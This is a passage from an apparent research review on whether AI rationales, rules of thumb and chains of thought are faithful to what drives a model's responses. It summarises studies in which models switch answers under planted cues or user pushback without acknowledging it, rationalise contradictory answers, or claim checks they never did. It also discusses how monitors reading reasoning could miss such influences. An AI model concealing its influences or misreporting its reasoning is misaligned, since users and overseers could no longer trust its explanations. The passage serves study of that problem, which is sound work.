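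When Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed reasons that had been rejected by the same annotators who wrote them, α for the labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50. When they kept only reasons that most of the other annotators accepted, it rose to 0.69. The second increase is partly circular, because removing reasons that other annotators reject also tends to remove the labels they disagree with. The first is better evidence that some of the original disagreement was error. Even then, each pair still had an average of 1.5 different labels, which means much of the disagreement remained.

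*From Ground Truth to Measurement* argues that the disagreement in VariErr reflects stable differences between annotators more than random noise. Annotators differed in strictness, and some were consistently more willing to accept reasons from certain colleagues. When a sentence pair was ambiguous, annotators were more likely to depart from the majority label but less likely to reject their own reason later. If the ambiguity had merely confused them, we would expect them to have changed their minds more often.

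The paper's conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. Differences between sentence pairs mattered almost as much as differences between annotators. By the usual calculation for this type of model, annotators and sentence pairs together explain only about 42 per cent of the variation in the judgements. With only four annotators, one unusually strict person could also have a large effect. The results do show that some disagreement isn't noise, and that hiring more annotators wouldn't necessarily remove it.

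Majority voting removes legitimate variation along with errors. Muscato and colleagues point out that it hides differences between highlights. If three annotators each mark a different word, no word has a majority, and the combined highlight is empty. They also test highlights that weight each word by how many people marked it. Free-text reasons can't be averaged as simply, since a sentence halfway between "The stranger was in danger" and "The speaker feels guilty" might not be anyone's reason. A dataset can instead keep both sentences, so that a developer can check whether a model's rationale resembles either.

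### Why agreement doesn't make a model faithful

High agreement between annotators shows that a dataset is reliable, meaning that similar annotators would probably write similar rationales. If the annotators also accept each other's rationales, those rationales are plausible. Neither result shows what causes a model's response.

Perfect agreement could make an unfaithful model harder to detect. If every annotator gives the same reason, a model that reacts only to trigger words can learn to write that reason too, and its rationale will match theirs.

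Disagreement creates a different problem, because a model can learn how often people give each reason without learning which reason applies to its own response. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators mention the stranger's danger and 40 per cent mention the speaker's guilt. The loss is lowest when the model gives the reasons at those rates. If it writes its reason after the reply, and only the danger influenced the reply, it will still cite the speaker's guilt 40 per cent of the time.

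The annotators in this example may all have described their own reasons accurately, since some could have been influenced by the danger and others by the guilt. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the reasons are bad or that a model can't give a faithful one. Researchers can only find out whether a model's reasons are faithful by testing the model itself.

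## Does the response depend on the rationale?

A rationale that comes before the response can influence it, but the order alone doesn't guarantee that it will. A model might write "You should look out for others" and then give the reply it would have given after any other sentence. Researchers have tested for this by adding rationales, removing them and changing their content.

### Why a model can ignore its rationale

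Training teaches a model to use the rationale only as far as this lowers the loss on the response. For an ideal predictor, one that always assigns the true probabilities, information theory gives the exact size of the reduction. If the predictor sees only the context, its expected loss on the response is the entropy H(U | C). If it also reads the rationale, its expected loss is H(U | C, R). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

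I(U; R | C) = H(U | C) − H(U | C, R)

The capital letters stand for the context, rationale and response as they vary across the data. In the earlier example with two rules and two replies, a predictor's expected loss is 0.61 without the rule and 0.48 with it, a reduction of 0.13.

Suppose that 99 out of 100 people would answer the overdose message by urging the speaker to get help. The expected loss without a rule is then only 0.056, so no rule can lower it by more than that. When the context almost determines the response, the mutual information is close to zero, and training does little to make the model use the rationale.

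The same happens when the context determines the rationale. If every message about an untreated overdose comes with "You should look out for others", the rule adds no information beyond the message. A model that bases its reply on the rule can then make the same predictions on the training data as one that uses the message, and so have the same loss. Their predictions would differ only if someone paired the message with a different rule.

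An important limit of this argument is that real models aren't ideal predictors. The steps of a long sum follow entirely from the sum, so given the sum, their mutual information with the answer is zero. But a model that needs the steps as working memory may still depend on them heavily. The argument is strongest for replies that need no written steps.

### Valid and broken explanations

In an early experiment on dialogue, now mainly of historical interest, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested whether models distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They made a corrupted version of each explanation that their annotators had accepted, then compared a model's average loss per token with the valid version and with the corrupted one.

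One test gave the model the conversation and the rationale, and measured its loss on the response, p(u | c, r). A second test gave it the conversation and the response, added the question "why", and measured its loss on the rationale, p(r | c, u).

In some corruptions, Zhou and colleagues broke the logic but left a readable sentence, by swapping the cause and the effect, negating the link between them, or substituting an explanation that annotators had rejected for the same response. In others, they garbled the text by shuffling the words, reversing their order, or deleting 30 per cent of them.

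The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model had a lower loss with the valid explanation. Each range covers four dialogue datasets, and random guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Loss on response, broken logic | Loss on response, garbled text | Loss on explanation, broken logic | Loss on explanation, garbled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 57–64 | 71–87 | 46–49 | 91–93 |
| GPT-2 trained on Topical-Chat | 49–50 | 76–81 | 55–57 | 96–97 |
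| BlenderBot | 46–55 | 41–49 | 58–60 | 83–87 |
| BART-base | 53–60 | 36–43 | 39–44 | 50–52 |
| BART-large | 48–52 | 49–57 | 40–42 | 88–94 |

People who saw a sample of the same pairs chose the valid explanation 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

When predicting the explanation itself, most of the models assigned lower probability to garbled text, as expected, since language models learn to do this with ungrammatical text. But only predicting the response from the explanation tests whether the response depends on it. In that test, garbling the explanation made the response less probable for DialoGPT and the GPT-2 model, but had little effect or even made it more probable for the other three. Breaking the explanation's logic had little effect on any model. DialoGPT did best, but its loss on the response rose by at most 0.03 per token on average, which would make a 15-token reply about 1.6 times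 as probable with the intact explanation as with the broken one. In about four pairs out of ten, DialoGPT assigned the response a higher probability with the broken explanation.

These results don't show that the models ignored the explanations. The explanation for the delighted reply about the house ends with "I am so happy", which is almost what the speaker says. The swapped, negated and shuffled versions contain the same words, so a model that just copies words from the explanation would benefit about equally from all of them. Zhou and colleagues compared explanations with other explanations rather than with no explanation, so their results show that the logic had little influence on the response, though the words may have had more.

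An early version of Zhou and colleagues' study, which used fewer dialogues, gives separate results for each corruption. When DialoGPT had to predict the response, it favoured valid explanations over negated ones 72 per cent of the time, but over explanations that annotators had rejected only 49 per cent of the time. It may have reacted to the word "not" rather than to whether the explanation made sense. When DialoGPT had to predict the explanation, it favoured the negated version about two thirds of the time.

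The models might have failed because they had never seen explanations in this position. To check, Zhou and colleagues trained BART-base on half of their valid explanations and tested it on the rest. In both directions, it still chose correctly only about 60 per cent of the time when the logic was broken. This figure may overstate its understanding, because none of the valid explanations contained a negated link and the model could have learned to avoid such links. The GPT-2 model had also learned to write responses from a supplied sentence of knowledge, but its response was no more likely after a valid explanation than after a logically broken one.

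BART-base was trained on only about 780 explanations, and all these models were tiny by current standards. A current model could probably tell a valid explanation from a swapped one easily, but that wouldn't show that its own replies depend on whether the explanation is valid.

### Replies with and without rules of thumb

In 2022, Kim and colleagues trained two versions of a dialogue model called Prost on ProsocialDialog and several other datasets. One version learned to write a rule of thumb and then a reply, and the other learned to write only the reply. They also gave the first version the rule that the human worker had used, and measured how well each setup predicted or matched the worker's reply:

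| Setup | Perplexity (lower is better) | Word overlap with the worker's reply (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 6.31 | 30.30 |
| Prost's own rule, then reply | 6.22 | 31.13 |
| Worker's rule, then reply | 6.16 | 32.78 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the worker's rule lowered the loss by ln(6.31/6.16), or about 0.024 per token and about 0.48 over a 20-token reply. In the illustration from MIRI's story, reading the dungeon master's thought lowered the loss by 6.8 on the name "Morven" alone. The comparison is rough, because the figure for Morven is invented and real models aren't ideal predictors, but it fits the expectation that a one-sentence norm gives a model little information that it couldn't infer from the conversation.

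More than half of the small gain came before Prost was given the worker's rule. Prost generated its own rule from the context alone, so that rule couldn't add information about what the worker would say. The fall from 6.31 to 6.22 must therefore have another cause, such as the effect of training on rules, the extra text, or chance differences between two training runs. The fall from 6.22 to 6.16, about 0.01 per token, is better evidence that the rule's content matters, because only the rule changed.

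Human judges also saw little difference. They compared pairs of replies to 400 test conversations and preferred the version with rules in 29.6 per cent of cases, the version without rules in 21.9 per cent, and neither in the rest. When judging whether the replies encouraged good behaviour, they rated 69.8 per cent of the pairs as ties.

The two versions differed much more when they replied to toxic comments from Reddit, which they had not trained on. The version with rules disagreed with 38.7 per cent of the comments, and the other with 14.8 per cent. An automatic classifier rated 19.3 per cent of the replies from the version with rules as offensive, against 6.0 per cent from the other. Kim and colleagues think the classifier misclassified replies that repeated a slur in order to reject it.

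Learning to write rules had a clear effect on how Prost replied to these comments, but the comparison doesn't show that each reply followed its rule. The two versions differed in their training as well as in the text in their context. Prost might have learned both to disagree with toxic comments and to write disapproving rules, without basing its replies on those rules.

A further experiment avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues trained a separate model, Canary, to detect whether a conversation needs caution and to generate suitable rules. They added its rules to the prompts of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and Instruct GPT-3, for 600 conversations. Judges preferred the replies generated with the rules two to three times as often as those generated without them, both overall and for encouraging good behaviour. With Canary's rules, GPT-3 did about as well overall as Instruct GPT-3, which had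 received much more training.

Each pair of replies came from the same model, so the added rules must have caused the improvement. But the test only compared replies with a rule to replies without one. An unrelated rule, such as "It's wrong to spread rumours", might also have improved the reply to the overdose message, simply by signalling that the conversation was about right and wrong. To rule this out, researchers would have to give GPT-3 rules from unrelated conversations and see whether its replies improved as much.

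### Longer rationales from another model

Rules of thumb are short and often obvious, so a longer rationale might influence the response more. *Dialogue Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Commonsense-aware Conversational Agents* (Chae, Song and colleagues, 2023) used rationales made of several questions and answers about what the speakers know, feel and want. ChatGPT wrote ten candidates for each turn of 10,000 dialogues, and the researchers removed about a quarter of these candidates. They then trained a smaller model, DOCTOR, to write such rationales from the conversation so far.

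One of their filters resembles the mutual-information argument. They kept a rationale only if it met this condition, where a separate dialogue model supplied the probabilities:

p(u | c, r) / p(u | c) > 0.95

The logarithm of this ratio measures how much reading the rationale reduces the loss on a single example. For an ideal predictor, the average of this reduction over the data is the conditional mutual information I(U; R | C). The threshold of 0.95 is lenient because a rationale can pass it while making the recorded response up to 5 per cent less likely.

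A rationale can also pass because it reveals the response, which ChatGPT had access to when it wrote the rationale. In one dialogue, a man thanks his friend for picking up a coffee mug he had left behind. The rationale suggests that the friend wants to show he understands how important coffee is to the man. This idea appears in the friend's next line but nowhere earlier in the conversation. When DOCTOR is in use, it generates rationales without access to the response, so it can't base them on what the response contains.

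Chae and colleagues then placed DOCTOR's rationales before the conversation and asked ChatGPT for the next turn. Judges found the reply more natural than ChatGPT's usual one in 67 per cent of comparisons and more specific in 58 per cent. The replies did not differ significantly in how consistent or engaging they were. Judges also found replies more natural with DOCTOR's rationales than with ChatGPT's own, again in 67 per cent of comparisons.

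These results suggest that the rationale's content makes some difference, because not every added text helped. Adding statements from some other common-sense knowledge systems lowered ChatGPT's automatic scores on the same dialogues. Chae and colleagues also trained one version of DOCTOR on rationales that passed a check for fitting the conversation and another on rationales that failed it. The first version led to more natural replies in 70 per cent of comparisons. A relevant rationale is therefore better than an irrelevant one, but it still isn't clear whether replacing one relevant rationale with another would change the reply to match.

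More recent work examines this dependence in more detail, but for labels instead of replies. In *Social Scaffolds*, Dutt, Rosé and Sap (2025) used GPT-4o and other language models to generate roughly 200,000 rationales for messages from six datasets, on tasks such as persuasion, bargaining, empathy and implicit hate speech. The rationales described the speaker's intention, the listener's likely reaction, or what both took for granted. A small model, Flan-T5, then predicted whether a message fitted a label, with or without the rationale.

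Rationales helped with some tasks and not others. Adding the speaker's intention raised the F1 score for implicit hate speech from 62.7 to 67.9, but lowered it for empathy from 90.9 to 89.4. The benefit was more consistent when the model was trained on one task and tested on another, with intentions improving the overall result for 28 of the 30 pairs of tasks.

Dutt and colleagues also tested the model with only the rationale as input. It did significantly worse than a model that saw only the message, even if it had trained on rationales alone, so the rationales didn't contain everything the model needed. In another test, they kept the message but deleted words from the rationale or replaced them with synonyms. The model did worse as they altered more of the text, and deletions did more harm than synonyms.

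We would expect this pattern if meaning matters, because synonyms preserve most of the meaning and deletions destroy it. But deletions also make a text shorter and less natural, which could itself be harmful. The test shows only that the model used the rationales, although Dutt and colleagues present it as evidence about whether rationales are necessary. Flan-T5 already scored between 63 and 91 on the six tasks without any.

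Their study leaves response generation to future work, and the result may not apply to it. A single phrase in a rationale is less likely to determine a whole reply than a label, which has one correct value that the phrase can point to directly. For example, the rationale "Seller feels questioned" helped the model recognise an attempt to cast doubt on the seller.

### Improvement and control

Rationales improved the output in most of these experiments, but this does not show that the models followed what the rationales said, because a rationale can improve a response in other ways. Training on it may change the model even if the model later ignores the text. Extra text also lets the model do more computation, which is probably why rows of dots have helped some models solve problems. A rule may also set a serious tone without influencing the advice.

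A rationale can also control a response without improving it. Suppose someone replaces Prost's rule with "You should mind your own business", and Prost no longer objects to the overdose. The reply is worse, but the change is good evidence that the rule affects what Prost says.

Anyone who reads rationales to understand a model needs to tell these effects apart, because a rationale that only improves replies on average doesn't explain any particular reply. To separate the effects, researchers could give one trained model four kinds of rationale for the same conversation: its own, none at all, one from an unrelated conversation, and a sensible one that supports a different reply. If the unrelated rationale helps as much as the model's own, the improvement doesn't depend on the rationale's content. If the model gives the reply that the sensible alternative supports, the content has some influence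 on the reply.

### Tests that edit the rationale

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic developed a set of editing tests for question answering. Mehta describes four of them in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026). To see how they would apply to dialogue, suppose a model writes this rationale before urging the speaker to get help: "The stranger could have died. People should look out for each other. The speaker needs to call for help next time."

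| Edit | Example | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the rationale short | Keep only "The stranger could have died." | If the reply stays the same, the model may not have needed the rest |
| Inserting an error | Change the first sentence to "The stranger was only asleep." | If the reply becomes less urgent, the model used that sentence |
| Paraphrasing | "That person's life was at risk", and so on | If the reply changes, it depends on the wording as well as the meaning |
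| Replacing it with filler | A row of dots | If the reply stays the same, the model may not have needed the words |

Paraphrasing the rationale is also a way to check for hidden messages, which Lanham worried about in her proposal. If a model had encoded information in its choice of words, a paraphrase would probably remove it, and the reply might change.

These tests are easier to apply to questions with one short answer. Two replies to the overdose message will rarely match word for word, so researchers have to decide which differences count. They can sort replies into types, such as those that urge the speaker to get help and those that don't, but this misses smaller changes in tone. They can instead measure how the edit changes the probability of one fixed reply, as Zhou and colleagues did. This can detect small effects but doesn't show what the model would have written after the edit.

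Mehta removed all the reasoning, which is the most drastic way to cut it short. Four models solved 100 school mathematics problems with written steps, and then had to answer the same problems with only a number. The two answers differed in 54 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2, 44 per cent for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26 per cent for Gemini-3-flash. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect, because a model can use the written steps to reach the correct answer and still reach it another way without them.

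These measurements may also be unreliable. When Mehta drew five attempts per problem instead of one, the share for Claude rose from 27 to 89 per cent. Drawing more attempts shouldn't change how the model produces each one, so a jump this large suggests a problem with the test.

### Removing one step at a time

Researchers can learn more by editing one sentence of the reasoning at a time. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this with 16 models on up to six non-dialogue tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and judging whether a review is positive. They removed each sentence in turn to see whether the answer changed (necessity), and gave the model each sentence alone to see whether it reached the same answer (sufficiency).

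Removing a sentence changed GPT-5.4's verdict on a review only 0.1 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6's answer to a mathematics problem 4.8 per cent of the time. It changed the answers of o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, about 88 per cent of the time on both tasks.

Basu and Chakraborty use the term "scaffolding" for reasoning that improves the answers even though no single sentence matters. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5, which solved 96 per cent of mathematics problems with written steps and 2 per cent without them, yet changed its answer only 1 per cent of the time when one sentence of its reasoning was removed. Here again, improvement differs from control, since a model can need to write out its reasoning without needing any particular sentence in it.

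Some of these numbers are hard to believe, however. Random guessing would correctly judge about half of a balanced set of reviews, but Kimi-K2.5 scored between 0 and 3 per cent when it had to answer directly. The model probably failed to give usable answers, in which case the score doesn't measure its ability to judge the reviews. The same problem may affect the results for o4-mini, which reached its original verdict from a single sentence only 1.6 per cent of the time, although there were just two possible verdicts. If edited prompts often led to unusable answers, that could also explain its high necessity score.

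Low necessity scores are also ambiguous, because the remaining sentences may make up for the missing one. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for GPT-5.4. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing a sentence should change the answer at most 1/k of the time, so a rate of 0.1 per cent would require at least 1,000 routes. But their formula implies at most 1,000 routes, and two would be enough to explain the finding, since blocking one would leave the other.

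Reviews that the researchers wrote themselves gave a more informative result. When a review contained one clear signal, removing a sentence of reasoning changed Claude Opus's verdict 3 per cent of the time. When the signals conflicted, as with terrible acting but a beautiful story, the verdict changed 35 per cent of the time. The rate rose from 8 to 28 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18 to 30 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. This fits the mutual-information argument, since reasoning mattered more when the review itself didn't settle the answer. In dialogue, a rationale might likewise have more influence when the user needs both comfort and a warning.

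### Edits the model would never write

All of these tests assume that a model treats an edited rationale as it would treat its own. Basu and Chakraborty call this assumption the key limitation of their method. If the model detects that a step is missing, it may infer it, and the test will then underestimate how much the step mattered.

The test can also overstate how much the response depends on the rationale. A model that has never seen a row of dots before a reply may produce a worse reply because the input is strange, even if it normally ignores its rationale. Basu and Chakraborty found that shuffling the sentences gave results consistent with removing them, which is some reassurance. But a shuffled rationale is also unlike anything the model would write, so both tests could have this problem.

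One way around this is to use only rationales the model writes itself. A researcher can give a rationale-first model the same context many times, let it write a different rationale each time, and compare the replies. This works as a randomised experiment because, with the context fixed, the choice of rationale depends only on random sampling, and the rationale can affect the reply only through its text. If the replies differ systematically with the rationale, the rationale must have caused the difference.

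In the earlier example with two rules, the model would urge the speaker to get help in about 86 per cent of samples with the first rule and 33 per cent with the second, so the researcher would have found a strong effect without editing anything.

This method fails if the model always writes the same rule, because there is nothing to compare. It also can't separate a rule's meaning from its wording. Researchers still need to edit the text to do that.

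### How much of a change to credit to meaning

An invented example shows why an editing test needs a comparison. A researcher takes 100 conversations like the one about the overdose. For each one, the model writes a rule and then a reply, always choosing the most probable token so that the same input gives the same reply. The researcher then negates every rule, so that "You should look out for others" becomes "You shouldn't look out for others", and has the model reply again. The model gives a different type of reply in 8 of the 100.

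The researcher then restores the original rules and paraphrases them, for example as "It's important to take care of other people". This time, 5 replies change. The paraphrases keep the meaning, so these changes must come from the wording. If negation changes the wording about as much as paraphrasing does, only 3 of the 8 percentage points can be attributed to the rules' meaning.

Even those 3 points could be due to chance. If the researcher had used a separate set of 100 conversations for each edit, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points either way. Distinguishing a 3-point difference from chance would take more than 500 conversations per edit. The assumption about wording may also be wrong, since a negation can change a single word while a paraphrase changes most of them. If so, meaning might account for more than 3 points.

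The researcher should also check that the changed replies match the edit, as in MIRI's editing test. For example, a matching reply might tell the speaker to forget about the stranger.

The 92 replies that didn't change are difficult to interpret too. The model may have ignored the rule, or the message may have been enough to produce the same reply without it. A current model may also have understood the negated rule but declined to follow it, because developers train models not to give harmful advice. The unchanged reply would then wrongly suggest that the model never uses its rules. A better edit would use a rule that the model has no reason to reject, such as "You should comfort people who feel guilty". If this edit changes the reply from urging the speaker to get help to reassuring them, and a paraphrase of the original rule doesn't, the rule's meaning probably caused the change.

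## Does the rationale state what influenced the response?

Editing tests show whether a response depends on the words of a rationale, but they can't reveal an influence that the rationale leaves out. To find an omission, researchers have to know of something that influenced the response, and the simplest way to know is to add the influence themselves.

### How the cue test works

A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the cued answer, the cue probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the cue:

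acknowledgement rate = acknowledged switches / all switches to the cued answer

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model 200 questions, then repeats each one with a user's opinion that favours a different answer from the model's first. The model keeps its original answer to 150 questions and changes its answer to 50. In 20 of those 50 cases, it writes that the user's opinion affected its answer, so the acknowledgement rate is 20/50, or 40 per cent. Dividing by all 200 questions would give 10 per cent, but this would wrongly count the model as omitting an influence in the 150 cases where the opinion didn't change its answer.

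The smaller denominator has a drawback, because it hides how often the model gives in to the cue. Two more invented models illustrate this:

| | Stubborn model | Suggestible model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the cue | 200 | 200 |
| Switches to the cued answer | 10 | 100 |
| Acknowledged switches | 2 | 80 |
| Acknowledgement rate | 20% | 80% |
| Unacknowledged switches | 8 | 20 |

The suggestible model has a much higher acknowledgement rate, but the cue sways 10 per cent of its answers without being mentioned, compared with 4 per cent for the stubborn model.

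Some switches also happen by chance. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that adding the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" changed 1 to 4 per cent of models' answers. If a switch was accidental, the model is right not to attribute it to the cue.

### Results for reasoning models

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, which Barez and colleagues describe, Turpin's team always put the correct multiple-choice option in the same position in the prompt, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question, even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

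Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them with six types of cue on multiple-choice exam questions. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that changed its answers about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

Chua and Evans found a higher rate for R1. When they told it that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, R1 acknowledged the professor's influence in 59 per cent of the cases where it switched. DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base but without R1's reasoning training, did so in 7 per cent. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o, which judged the results, counted an acknowledgement only if the reasoning showed that the professor's opinion had changed the answer, not if it merely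 repeated the opinion.

The professor was the most favourable of seven cues for R1:

| Cue | R1 switched (%) | R1 acknowledged (%) | V3 acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 18.7 | 59.4 | 6.5 |
| A long argument for one option | 10.5 | 34.1 | 0 |
| A wrong answer to the same question, given as an example | 9.5 | 25.4 | 0 |
| A black square beside the correct answer in each example | 12.9 | 25.2 | 0.8 |
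| The same with a white square | 8.2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 9.2 | 6.4 | 0 |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two figures for R1 differ mostly because Chen and colleagues' 39 per cent covers six types of cue, while Chua and Evans's 59 per cent covers only one. R1's simple average over all seven of Chua and Evans's cues is about 25 per cent, which is below Chen and colleagues' figure. The two studies also used different judges and partly different questions, so the remaining gap is hard to interpret. R1's advantage over V3 is clearer, since V3 averages just over 1 per cent on the same seven cues.

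Chua and Evans suspect that V3 acknowledges fewer cues because of how developers train such models. A reward model usually scores the whole text of an ordinary model's output, whereas R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers. To explore this, they collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer, where only one acknowledged the cue. They used GPT-4o in place of a reward model to rate how well each response followed the user's instructions. For the professor cue, GPT-4o rated the response without the acknowledgement higher in 74 to 84 per cent of pairs, depending on which model had written them.

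This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o wasn't the reward model the developers used and some of the samples were small. But it matters for dialogue models trained with preference data such as HelpSteer3-Preference, because a reply that admits "I changed my mind because you sounded sure" may look weaker than one that confidently gives another reason.

### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues. In 10,276 cases, the models switched to the answer the cue suggested.

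Young classified these cases in two ways. In the main one, he asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning relied on the cue to reach the answer. In the other, he first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. If the search found nothing, three other language models voted.

| What the cue claims | Acknowledged, Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, phrase search and vote (%) |
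|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question list this as the correct answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

A sixth cue, which moved the suggested answer to the first position, changed too few answers for Young to include it in this comparison.

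Both methods assessed the same responses, but their rates for the professor differ by 43 percentage points. A model might write, "The professor believes D, but I'll work it out myself", then argue for D on other grounds. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance on the professor might not. The overall rate was 69.7 per cent by the first method and 82.6 per cent by the second.

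With Sonnet 4 as the judge, results range from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Some models rank very differently under the other method, although Young considers the ranking stable across the two. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh to first, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth.

In Young's test, R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that he may have used a later version of R1, and that his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. Estimates for R1 range from about 25 to 75 per cent, depending on the cues and the judge, so a single rate is hard to interpret without knowing how researchers measured it.

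The rates also leave out how often each model switched its answer to follow a cue. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged cues far less often than Qwen3.5-27B, but it also switched half as often (22.4 per cent of the time, against 44.6). By a rough estimate, users of either model would receive an answer swayed by an unacknowledged cue about 14 per cent of the time. This figure is each model's switch rate multiplied by the share of its switches that went unacknowledged.

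Young concludes that a model's family and training method predict acknowledgement better than its size. The evidence that size matters little is fairly good. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only 7 per cent of the variation between models, and two models with 32 billion parameters differed by almost 25 percentage points. The case for training method is weaker, because Young didn't vary it on its own. He lists reinforcement learning as the training method for both the best model and the worst. Newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen did better than older ones from the same developer, but they may also have differed in their data, architecture and size.

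Using a phrase search, Young also found that about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought mentioned the cue, but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short answer has little room for an explanation. The difference is still important for dialogue, because users who are shown only the final reply may miss an acknowledgement that the model wrote in its reasoning.

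### When the user gives an opinion

Most of these cues, such as an answer key in the user's message, are rare outside experiments. But users often state their own opinions, so a user's opinion is the most relevant cue for a dialogue model. It is also one of the least studied here. Chua and Evans used a professor's opinion instead because they found that current models were less influenced by a user's. Young calls his cue "sycophancy", but it is also a professor's opinion, so it doesn't test whether a model defers to the user.

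The closest result, in the last row of Chua and Evans's table, comes from a test in which the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" Nine of the ten models tested never acknowledged that this reply had changed their answer, and the reasoning version of Qwen did so in 2.4 per cent of cases. R1 rarely changed its answer, so its score of zero is based on few examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's zero is more informative, because it changed its answer 43 per cent of the time.

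A user who objects and then gets a new answer can guess that the objection had an effect, but can't tell whether the model found a mistake or merely gave in. The models usually answered these exam questions correctly at first, so a change was usually for the worse. A user who read a confident argument for the new answer would have little reason to suspect this.

In a conversation, a model's input also includes its own earlier replies. Young's models acknowledged the claim about an earlier conversation less often than any other cue, and Chua and Evans's models rarely acknowledged an inserted answer presented as their own. Young thinks models have more difficulty acknowledging social pressure than reporting rule-breaking, which safety training may encourage them to mention. He also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful cues in logic puzzles but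 fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If this pattern holds in dialogue, a monitor reading the rationales might learn that a model used a stolen answer key but not that a user's insistence influenced its response.

OpenAI's Patient Opinion test, which is closer to an ordinary conversation, supports the same conclusion, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often gave a rationale that looked independent of the cue. But none of these results comes from a model trained on dialogue rationales.

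The form of the training data could determine such a model's acknowledgement rate. Rules of thumb leave little room to mention the user's opinion, so a model that has learned to write nothing else would have a rate close to zero, even if every rule it wrote had influenced its reply. MIRI's format does leave room to acknowledge an influence, because the thoughts in braces describe the dungeon master's own thinking. An author could write, "The player keeps asking for a fight, so I'll give them one" (an invented example).

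The test also needs changes for dialogue. In the overdose conversation, a researcher would add "I think strangers' problems are none of my business" and look for replies that approve of the speaker's silence. Sampled replies vary, so one pair proves little. If the model approves in 2 of 20 replies without the opinion and in 9 of 20 with it, the opinion probably caused about 7 of those 9, but nobody can tell which 7. If the model mentions the opinion in only 3 of the 9, it has probably left out the cause in at least 4 cases.

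### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue

A cue test shows only how a model treats influences that researchers thought to add. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden influences on answers to ordinary factual questions. They asked 15 leading models of the time to compare two things, such as whether one place is south of another, then swapped the two and asked again. Answering "no" both times is a contradiction, since one place cannot be both north and south of the other.

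In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the response shown it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the researchers asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that comparing places on different continents this way isn't meaningful. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

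Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions, and its mistakes had to go in that direction. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met these conditions for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

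These rates are much lower than the roughly 61 per cent of influential cues that Chen and colleagues found R1 left out, but the denominators differ. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where a known cue had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair of questions, including those where the model had no strong bias. The low rates show that this particular contradiction is rare, but not how often a model mentions its bias when it has one.

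The contradictions may also arise because changing the word order leads the model to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning could accurately describe how it reached each answer. In a median of 52 per cent of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts but not its type of argument, so differences in recall could explain many of them. In a median of 18 per cent, the model kept the same facts but argued differently, which is stronger evidence that it was defending an answer it already favoured. Arcuschin and colleagues could also partly detect the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

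They found another kind of unfaithful reasoning in difficult mathematics. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, to find every n for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every n above 1. The answer was right, but the response contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

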